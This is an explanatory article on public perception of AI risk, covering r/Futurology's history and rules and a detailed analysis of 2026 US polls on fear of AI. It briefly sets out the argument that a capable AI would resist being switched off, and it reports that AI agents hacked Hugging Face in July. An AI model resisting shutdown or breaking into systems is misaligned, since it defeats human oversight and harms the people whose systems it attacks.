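# Public perception of AI risk and how online forums such as Reddit's r/Futurology discuss AGI

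## AGI, AI risk and the forums where they are discussed

Public perception of AI risk is what people outside the field of artificial intelligence believe about advanced AI and the harm it could do. Pollsters measure those beliefs with surveys, and psychologists try to shift them in experiments. Other researchers study what people write unprompted, much of it on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post under an invented name. r/Futurology, a Reddit forum about the future with more than 20 million subscribers, is one of the largest places where non-specialists argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how it would affect them.

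### AGI and superintelligence

AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) contrasts it with narrow AI, which handles one task or a small range of tasks, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. The large language models behind chatbots are harder to classify. They write, program and reason across many subjects, and people disagree about whether they fall short of AGI and, if so, by how much. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who claimed in 2023 that language models already embody AGI. It also lists definitions with other criteria, such as learning without supervision, solving new kinds of problem, or outperforming humans economically.

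Better wording may not settle what counts as AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people define intelligence differently because they hold different values, including different ideas of which machines are worth building. Even if that argument is wrong, two people can watch the same model do the same work, agree on the facts, and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who study language software, left the term "AGI" undefined because some respondents would object to any definition. Each answer therefore depends on what the respondent took the term to mean, as does each comment in a forum thread about AGI.

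Superintelligence would go beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). AGI is one proposed route to it. A machine about as able as its designers could design a somewhat better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on until the machines were far more able than people. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The argument holds only if each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, the process levels off.

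r/Futurology has had its own vocabulary for all this for more than a decade. A moderator there with the username mind_bomber (2015), in *Glossary of Futurology*, defined AGI as the intelligence of a hypothetical machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. "Any" is a stricter test than "most". The glossary's "singularity" is the moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and radically changes civilization.

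### What people may mean by "AI risk"

An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is a risk that humanity is destroyed or its future permanently ruined. People could survive in a ruined future, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The glossary on r/Futurology defined the term much more broadly, as a future event that could do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", which would include a bad enough recession. Two people who call AI an existential risk could therefore mean very different things, depending on which definition they learned.

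Most worries about AI fall under one of four heads.

The most familiar risk is lost jobs. If AI matched people at every cognitive task, employers could replace labour widely, which is why *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* treats the arrival of AGI as a central question for economists. Software far short of AGI can also put people out of work. The glossary entry on technological unemployment repeats the long-standing reassurance from economics that new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. By 2025 the mood had become more pessimistic on Futurology Today, a small sister site that the same moderators run outside Reddit. One post there predicted that companies would lay off human workers as soon as they saw them as interchangeable with AI, which needs no pension or holidays.

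Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a terrorist getting help to design a virus or a government automating surveillance. In these cases the system does what its user wants. In a loss of control, an AI instead pursues aims its makers never intended, and people cannot stop or correct it. The usual argument for this risk is that almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others, replies that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless someone builds it in.

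Finally, extinction is an outcome that either misuse or loss of control could cause. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify how AI might cause extinction. That probably helped it gather signatures, but it also means that agreeing with the statement doesn't show what a person expects to happen. A person can also hold one of the four fears without the others. For example, someone can expect to lose their job to AI and still regard talk of extinction as science fiction.

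### How Reddit works

Reddit consists of subreddits, topic forums whose names begin with "r/". Reddit's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2024 lists more than 100,000 active subreddits and an average of 101.7 million daily visitors in the last quarter of that year. A year later, Reddit reported 121.4 million daily visitors. Slightly more than half of the visitors in the 2024 count came from outside the United States, although over 90% of posts were in English. Users don't have to give their real names. An American-sounding thread about AI and jobs may therefore include many people who are not American, and readers can't tell who they are.

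A user starts a thread by submitting a link or a text, and others comment underneath. Every post and comment starts with one upvote, and readers can vote it up or down anonymously. Its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an explainer in an academic journal, gives the example of 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes for a score of 8. Posts with high scores rise to the top of the page but drop as they age unless they collect more votes. A post from half an hour ago, for example, ranks above an hour-old post with the same score. Comments also appear with the highest scores first, unless the reader picks another order, such as "controversial", which favors comments with many upvotes and many downvotes.

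A post's score doesn't show how many people voted or why. A post with 500 upvotes and 495 downvotes scores 5, about the same as one that hardly anybody noticed. A downvote is supposed to mean that a post is not worth seeing, but according to The Daily Dot, most people vote on "whatever petty whim suits them at the moment". If a cheerful post about AGI sinks, the score doesn't show whether readers were tired of the topic, disliked the cheerfulness or suspected that a language model wrote the post.

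Votes and moderators both filter what readers see on Reddit. Moderators are volunteers who write and enforce a subreddit's rules. Reddit's *Content Policy* describes each community's culture as the joint product of those rules and its members' votes. Moderators can remove a post and ban its author from the subreddit for any reason. According to MakeUseOf, they cannot edit other people's words, see who voted, or truly delete anything, since "removing" a post only hides it from other users. Someone who scrolls through a forum to learn what its members think therefore sees only what got past both filters.

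Reddit's own employees, called administrators, have authority over the moderators. They enforce a short list of sitewide rules and can suspend accounts or shut down whole subreddits, but they mostly leave local decisions to the moderators. The Daily Dot wrote in 2014 that moderators "answer to no one except themselves", and that is still roughly right. However, Reddit has since barred anyone from moderating more than five communities with over 100,000 visitors each (TechBriefly, 2025). It expected the cap to affect about 0.1% of active moderators.

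### r/Futurology

A user called Xenophon1 created r/Futurology around 2012. Two years later, an opening came when Reddit removed r/technology from its list of about 25 "default" subreddits, to which every new account was automatically subscribed. Users had discovered that r/technology's moderators were secretly blocking headlines that contained any of some 50 terms, including "NSA" and "Bitcoin". r/Futurology's moderators then announced that their forum would join the defaults, as Alfonso reported at the time in *Meet Reddit's newest 'front page' community, r/futurology*.

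r/Futurology had 163,000 members and 28 moderators, or one for every 5,800 members, while r/technology had about ten moderators for more than five million members. Xenophon1 told people applying to be moderators that the team had once voted on every deletion and ban, but had reluctantly stopped after the forum passed 100,000 subscribers. The content was mild, and eight of the ten most popular posts in the forum's history were weekly infographics summarizing science news.

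Reddit had not yet confirmed the promotion when Alfonso wrote, but the forum's later growth looks like that of a default subreddit. Around 2015, mind_bomber recalled watching it grow from several thousand subscribers to over 3.5 million in a little more than two years as a moderator. Other forums that Reddit promoted in 2014 grew similarly. r/NotTheOnion, which collects news stories that read like satire, went from about 240,000 subscribers to over three million within a year.

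The Daily Dot worried at the time that millions of newcomers might not "care a whit" for the rules that had made such forums special. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, tested that fear on more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits that became defaults in 2013 and 2014. They compared the year before the change with the six months around it and the year after. The average comment score fell by about a third of a point from near 5, then recovered to slightly above its old level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly less common, and the forums' language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Members did concentrate on a smaller share of the threads. r/Futurology was not among the ten, and a larger membership casts more votes, which could raise scores even if members liked the comments no better. The findings are still a reason not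 to assume that the influx of newcomers in 2014 erased whatever character r/Futurology had.

The study is more useful for showing that subscriber counts can overstate participation. Lin and colleagues found that the number of people commenting on r/Books each month fell by 8.5% in the year after it became a default, while its subscriptions grew. Many subscribers to a former default were added automatically and may never have opened it. The automatic subscriptions seem to have ended in May 2017, when the official list ended according to Mythos, a personal reference site, although *What Is Reddit?* still counted 49 defaults in the summer of 2019. r/Futurology nevertheless kept growing, to 20,398,753 subscribers by about early 2025, and Notifier's undated *Complete Subreddit Directory* lists 21.6 million. Since September 2025 Reddit has shown the public recent visitor numbers instead of subscriber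 totals, so later figures will not be comparable.

The forum's account of itself has shifted by one word. In 2014 it was for "speculation about the development of humanity, technology, and civilization". By about early 2025 r/Futurology described its business as "evidence-based speculation" on the same things. Thirteen posting rules stood beneath that description, and several of them bear on how an argument about AGI can go:

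- Whoever submits a post must add an opening comment, the "submission statement", that suggests a future-focused line of discussion.
- Comments must be on topic and long enough to contribute something. Moderators may remove those that dismiss well-established science without compelling evidence.
- Text posts must invite detailed discussion, and users should avoid general invitations to discuss topics that come up often.
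- New accounts must wait more than a day to comment and more than five days to post, and moderators remove contributions from accounts with heavily negative vote totals.
- Polls and surveys count as spam, and bots need the moderators' permission.

The remaining rules require civility and accurate titles, and cover matters such as memes, duplicates and old articles. None of the thirteen rules specifically addresses AGI or AI-written text, but the rule about frequently discussed topics lets moderators remove repeated threads about when AGI will arrive, whatever their slant. The ban on surveys prevents researchers from surveying members there.

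The 11 posts that appeared under those rules in early 2025 included a recruiting notice for a paid study of adolescent depression, which looks like the kind of promotion that the spam rule forbids. The other ten asked about topics such as anti-ageing treatments, microplastics and interstellar travel. None was mainly about AI, though one author guessed in passing that there was "no real AI" yet, since the big companies could not get their voice assistants to work. Eleven posts are far too few to measure how often the forum discusses AI, but they illustrate that AI is one of many subjects there.

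Two other subreddits often come up in the same arguments. r/singularity covers the technological singularity and related topics such as AI and human enhancement, and has about 4.0 million members. Most of them joined in 2023 and 2024, based on the yearly figures in The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*. r/accelerate is openly pro-AI, and according to the Latin Times, its founders set it up as an alternative to the more sceptical r/singularity and r/Futurology.

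### Kinds of evidence

Surveys can show how common a belief is in a population, if the sample resembles that population. Comparing groups shows where opinion divides, but seldom why. To learn whether an argument changes minds, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either the argument or something else. Text analysis shows what people bring up unprompted. Topic models group thousands of posts by subject, and sentiment analysis labels them positive, neutral or negative. The results describe posts, and a few very active users may have written a large share of them. Reading threads, along with their votes and removals, shows how a forum treats a particular opinion, but only in the threads researchers have read. Other studies address a newer problem by trying to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a post.

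The reliability of a survey depends heavily on how its respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. Every member has a known chance of selection, so researchers can estimate how far chance alone is likely to have shifted the result. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. This margin does not account for people who refuse to take part, who may differ from those who agree. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. The polling company picks a sample from the panel and weights it, counting some answers more heavily so that the mix of age, sex and education matches the census. Weighting can correct only for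 characteristics the company has measured. If panel members use AI more than neighbours of the same age and schooling who never joined, the difference stays in the result, which is a plausible concern when people answer questions about technology on a screen.

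## What representative surveys find about fear of advanced AI

Nearly three quarters of American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac draws a probability sample by having live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

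The exact question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026) compares recent surveys for the website Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and takes the answers to this question to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That interpretation is reasonable, but "could potentially" includes even unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can truthfully be very concerned, because everyone would die. The question also doesn't specify how AI might threaten survival, or whether "future AI systems" means next year's chatbots or a superintelligence.

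Fewer people express concern when pollsters ask how large the risk is. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll that Ipsos ran for the network and The Washington Post two weeks later, from 9 to 13 October, with 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Of these, 33% said that the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction. The two results are compatible. Perhaps a third of the public regards extinction as a serious prospect, and many others are uneasy about it but consider it unlikely.

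Some of the concern may also be a general feeling about AI that people express whatever the question. For an earlier release with nearly the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults in March how concerned they were about AI, without naming any danger. Again 38% were very concerned, the same share as when interviewers asked about the end of humanity, and 42% were somewhat concerned. These were different samples six months apart, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that all 38% have a settled view about extinction.

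News before the September interviews could also have raised the survival figure for a while. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had since promised to slow development of the most advanced models. However, the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. The March release has no result on human survival, so it is hard to tell how much of the 73% is new.

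### How precise the figures are

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey includes all the numbers needed to work out a basic margin of error from the sample size.

Sampling error is largest when the public is split 50–50 on a question. In that case, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) for a simple random sample of n people. For 1,320 people, it is 0.0138, or 1.38 percentage points. About 95 samples out of 100 will give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.38, or 2.70 points either way.

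The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a wider margin of error, 3.48 points, because of weighting. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 50 of the 1,000 people in a sample, the pollster counts each of them about twice to restore their share. A tenth of the result then depends on 50 people instead of 100, and if a few of them happen to have unusual opinions, weighting doubles their effect on the result.

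Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance (the square of the standard error). A common approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. If half of a sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (0.25 + 2.25) / 2 = 1.25, so the design effect is 1.25. The Annenberg survey's design effect is 1.67, which multiplies the margin of error by √1.67, or about 1.29, and raises it from 2.70 to the reported 3.48 percentage points. Its 1,320 weighted respondents therefore give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790 people.

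The September Quinnipiac poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Pollsters quote the margin for results near 50%, and it is smaller for results closer to 0% or 100%. For the 73% who were concerned about human survival, it is about 3.1 points, so the true figure probably lies between 70% and 76%, if chance is the only source of error. The margin for a change between two polls is larger because both results are uncertain. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which for the March and September polls is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or 4.8 points. The apparent dip from 55% to 53% is well within that margin.

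Smaller groups have much larger margins of error. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a July poll of 1,165 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The margin of error was 3.7 percentage points for the full sample and 8.2 for political independents.

The margin of error doesn't account for refusals, which are common. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population, then contacts them by post, email, telephone and in person. About 24.9% of households joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members sampled for the July poll completed it, which multiplies out to a response rate of 7.4%. NORC weights the answers by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote, but not by attitudes to technology.

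Surveys with different methods agree, which is the best reason to trust their findings. Roser compared five, leaving out opt-in polls because they may be biased. One was the March telephone poll, and the other four used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. A quirk of one panel can't explain that result, though all five surveys miss people who refuse every kind of survey.

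### Which dangers people rank highest

Fewer respondents in the October Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction (33%) than of more familiar dangers. ABC News reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of greater economic inequality.

The ranking of these risks is better evidence of what people expect than of what they fear, because calling a risk "high" is mostly a judgement about how likely it is. Someone might put the chance of mass job losses at 80% and of extinction at 10%, rate only job losses as "high", and still fear extinction more.

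The 62% of respondents feared that people will hand over their judgement to machines that work exactly as intended. This is surprising to someone familiar with the debate among AI researchers, because it is neither misuse nor loss of control in the usual sense. The figure reached 67% among adults under 50, so it does not simply reflect older people's complaints about the young.

Hacking by AI could mean an attack by a criminal using AI or by the system itself. In September, Quinnipiac interviewers asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans using AI concerned 52% more, and autonomous agents concerned 33% more. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of roughly six points, so clearly more people chose misuse than loss of control.

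The 52% who worry more about misuse may also fear autonomous AI, because they could give only one answer, and they may think misuse could be catastrophic. If 73% of adults are concerned about human survival and only 33% worry more about autonomous agents, then at least 40% are concerned about survival without putting autonomous agents first. Some of them may imagine a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, while others presumably fear both misuse and autonomous AI and had to pick one.

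People can also hold practical fears about AI and fears drawn from films at the same time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He worried mainly about jobs, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody, and said he did not know where AI would end up. A poll might count him as worried about work, extinction or both, depending on the question.

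Over a shorter horizon, everyday harms are the main concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on a list of areas that did not include human survival. In June and July, 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 6% expected a positive one. Children's safety online followed, with 61% negative and 11% positive, and then jobs, with 58% negative and 12% positive. In an earlier round in February and March, medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, with 57% expecting AI to help and 16% expecting it to do harm.

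Expectations about jobs are grim in every survey that covers them. In June, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Just 5% expected more jobs. But far fewer workers think they will lose their own. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities for people in general, while only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. (A year earlier the figures were 56% and 21%, so both fears are growing.)

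The same gap between self and society appears in the Ipsos poll, where 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. Perhaps people find AI tools useful in their own lives and mostly read about harm to others, or they may find it hard to imagine being harmed themselves. So someone who says AI threatens jobs or humanity may not feel personally threatened.

### How concern has changed since 2021

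Pew Research Center has the longest of these trends. It asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel", and people can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the most recent results, from 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The figures by age are from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

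| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | More concerned, under 30 (%) | More concerned, 50–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

A change in wording can't explain the 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, because the wording stayed the same over that period. Pew Research Center had used different wording in 2021, when it first told people that AI computer programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in daily life. Those examples could have made AI sound harmless and kept concern down, but by December 2022 Pew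 had dropped the introduction, and concern was practically unchanged at 38%.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the December survey began. By the following August, ChatGPT was famous and hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. Either could have alarmed people, as could news stories about cheating students or replaced workers, and annual surveys can't separate their effects. The rise is also not direct evidence that more people came to fear AGI, because the question is about AI in daily life.

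The national figure has hardly moved since 2023, even though AI has become far more capable. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, so the younger group is now the more concerned of the two. The margins of error for age groups are wider than 1.8 points, but concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell in every survey, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline. Concern among adults aged 65 and over stayed near 60% throughout.

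The evidence is mixed on whether young people are more worried because they know AI better. In the March Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Yet in the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country in the next ten years and 29% expected a positive one, while among people who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected a negative effect and 9% a positive one. Using AI may reassure people, people who dislike it may avoid it, or both.

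Quinnipiac's trend on daily life looks steeper than Pew's. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%. The net rise in pessimism therefore corresponds more to the drop in undecided respondents than to the drop in optimists. Pew's question lets ambivalent people choose "equally concerned and excited", which may be one reason its trend was flatter.

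Many individuals can change their answers even when the totals stay stable. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in both early spring and summer 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. But the correlation between a person's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people therefore gave a different answer four months later. Some had changed their minds, and others probably never had a firm opinion.

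### What people want done

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Majorities of both main parties chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate panel surveyed in February, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

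The September Quinnipiac poll also asked what AI companies in the United States should do. Given four options, 30% of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or gave no answer.

77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast. The 13-point difference is too large to be chance, and a change in the news can't explain it because the interviews for both polls took place in the same week. Differences in method may contribute, but the answer options are the most likely cause. Someone who thinks the pace is "about right" may still accept a slowdown if the question is about safety and the alternative is a stop.

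The 30% supported a ban only until evaluators can judge whether the systems are safe, and respondents did not have to say what would count as safe enough or who would decide. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. When asked about "guardrails" in general, 91% said they were important, including 74% who said they were very important. The 86% is more informative because that question included a trade-off, while the question about guardrails mentioned no drawback and did not define them.

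Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development. Claims Journal reports that 69% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll agreed that staying ahead of China was important, while 81% put safety before innovation. Since the two shares add up to 150%, at least half of respondents must hold both views. The published results don't show which they would prioritize.

When AP-NORC asked adults to rate government priorities for AI, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Roughly half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to Fortune. Respondents could rate every item as important, so a lower score suggests indifference to that item more than a willingness to sacrifice it for another. "Human control" is a vague term that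 could mean preventing a superintelligence from taking over or ensuring that a person can overrule a chatbot that rejects an insurance claim.

Opinion has moved fastest on the data centres that run AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in summer, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The rise was just as large among people interviewed both times, so it was not caused by a change in who answered. Quinnipiac found a rise from 65% in March to 72% in September. Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of fear about advanced AI, because people can oppose them without having any view about AGI. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

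Few people trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In September, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. On 29 September, two days after the Quinnipiac interviews ended, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. The respondents hadn't heard of that deal, but the 86% supported a requirement, which a voluntary promise does not satisfy.

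Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but many trust neither party to handle it well. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. In the spring round, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were not sure. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, 23% said the Democrats, and 21% said the Republicans.

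## How question wording, sampling and sponsors change poll results

The share of Americans who view AI negatively ranges from 39% to 57% across the five probability surveys that Roser compared. Much of the difference comes from which answers each survey offered. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an answer that two of the other surveys did not include. The last column of the table counts only people who gave a positive or negative answer.

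| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) | Positive (%) | Negative among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 | 85 |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39 | 52 | 9 | 81 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the country over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 | 68 |
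| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 55 | none offered | 34 | 62 |
| Ipsos for ABC News, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57 | none offered | 42 | 58 |

When a survey offers a middle answer, fewer people give a negative or positive one, and the positive share falls more. In the three surveys that offered a middle answer, an average of 43% of respondents were negative about AI and 12% were positive, compared with 56% and 38% in the two that didn't. Much of the support for AI in two-way questions therefore seems to be weak. Ipsos also let respondents rate how good or bad AI was for society, and 17% chose "extremely bad" while 2% chose "extremely good".

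Whether people answer on a screen or by telephone also matters. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) poll, people answered on a screen, and about 1% avoided the good-or-bad question. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked by telephone, 11% gave no opinion.

The five questions also differ in subject, so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference. A better test is to ask the same people two questions, as NBC News did with 1,000 registered voters around the start of March. According to The Washington Times (2026), 57% said that the costs of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the reverse. When asked for their view of AI, 46% were negative, 26% were positive and the remaining 28% were neutral or unsure. The negative and positive shares were each about a fifth smaller than on the cost-benefit question, but the ratio between them hardly changed. The wording of Pew's question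 may therefore partly explain its ratio of nearly six to one. "Excited" is a strong word, and someone who calmly expects AI to cure diseases may still feel more concerned than excited.

Even the trend depends on which question is asked. The share of Gallup's respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, while the share of Pew's who were more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52%. Some people may have moved in and out of Gallup's middle group while remaining more concerned than excited.

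Roser claims in his title that more Americans are negative "no matter how you ask", but two questions outside his comparison had nearly even results. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good and 40% bad. Mentioning ChatGPT probably made the answers more positive, because it made people think of a tool they might use themselves. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI. Yet 57% in the same survey said AI was moving too fast, so optimism about AI doesn't rule out wanting it to slow down.

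Pollsters can also create a majority by adding answers together. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, asked voters which of four labels came closest to their view of AI. "A big threat" got 36%, "concerning" 35%, "intriguing" 21% and "exciting" 8%, and the institute reported that 71% held a negative view. But people who found AI both concerning and intriguing had to pick one. YouGov (2026), a polling company, avoided that problem by letting people choose every word that described their feelings. The most common choice was "cautious", at 54%, followed by "concerned" at 47% and "skeptical" at 38%.

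### From concern to belief in a risk

In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, and Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. A poll for Politico, conducted online by the London company Public First from 13 to 15 September, asked 2,064 adults about the risk itself. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, so Roser's conclusion holds, but with a smaller majority. If everyone who sees at least a moderate risk is also concerned, about 10% of adults are concerned without rating the risk that high.

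The polls agree more closely on the size of the more worried groups. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain", 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and 33% in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of extinction. Because the three polls worded their questions differently and recruited people in different ways, their agreement makes "about a third" a fairly solid estimate of how many people see the danger as large.

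"Almost certain" is harder to interpret, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the result. The majority depends on counting the 26% who called the risk moderate, and few people are terrified of a moderate risk. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

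An older result fits less well. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, half of Quinnipiac's figure 18 months later. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, cites the poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Warnings from the heads of AI companies may have alarmed people between the two polls. But YouGov surveys volunteers on a screen and Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, so it's unclear how much of the gap is a real change in opinion.

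### What can go wrong with opt-in panels

Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison. In one that he cites, 20% of American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

The 20% figure probably owes more to bad answers than to differences between young people who join panels and those who don't. Some members click through surveys without reading to collect the reward, and some lie about their age to qualify. If the true figure is 3% and careless respondents agree half the time, they would have to make up 36% of the young people in the sample to produce the 20%, because 0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 50 is about 20. If they agreed every time, about 18% would be enough.

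Careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs much more than estimates of common ones. If a tenth of the Politico sample had clicked "almost certain" without reading, the share of serious respondents who chose that answer would be about 8% instead of 17%, but the share who saw at least a moderate risk would only drop from 63% to 59%. An opt-in poll is therefore better evidence that most people are worried than that one in six expects the worst.

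CBS News and The Economist both poll with YouGov. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist poll of 18 to 21 September. That would be roughly 42% of adults if the three groups were about the same size.

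YouGov picks respondents from its opt-in panel so that they resemble the population. YouGov (2026) selected 1,559 adult citizens this way for a July poll in the Economist series. For a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News/YouGov (2026) weighted the answers by gender, age, race and education. Neither selection nor weighting removes people who answer carelessly.

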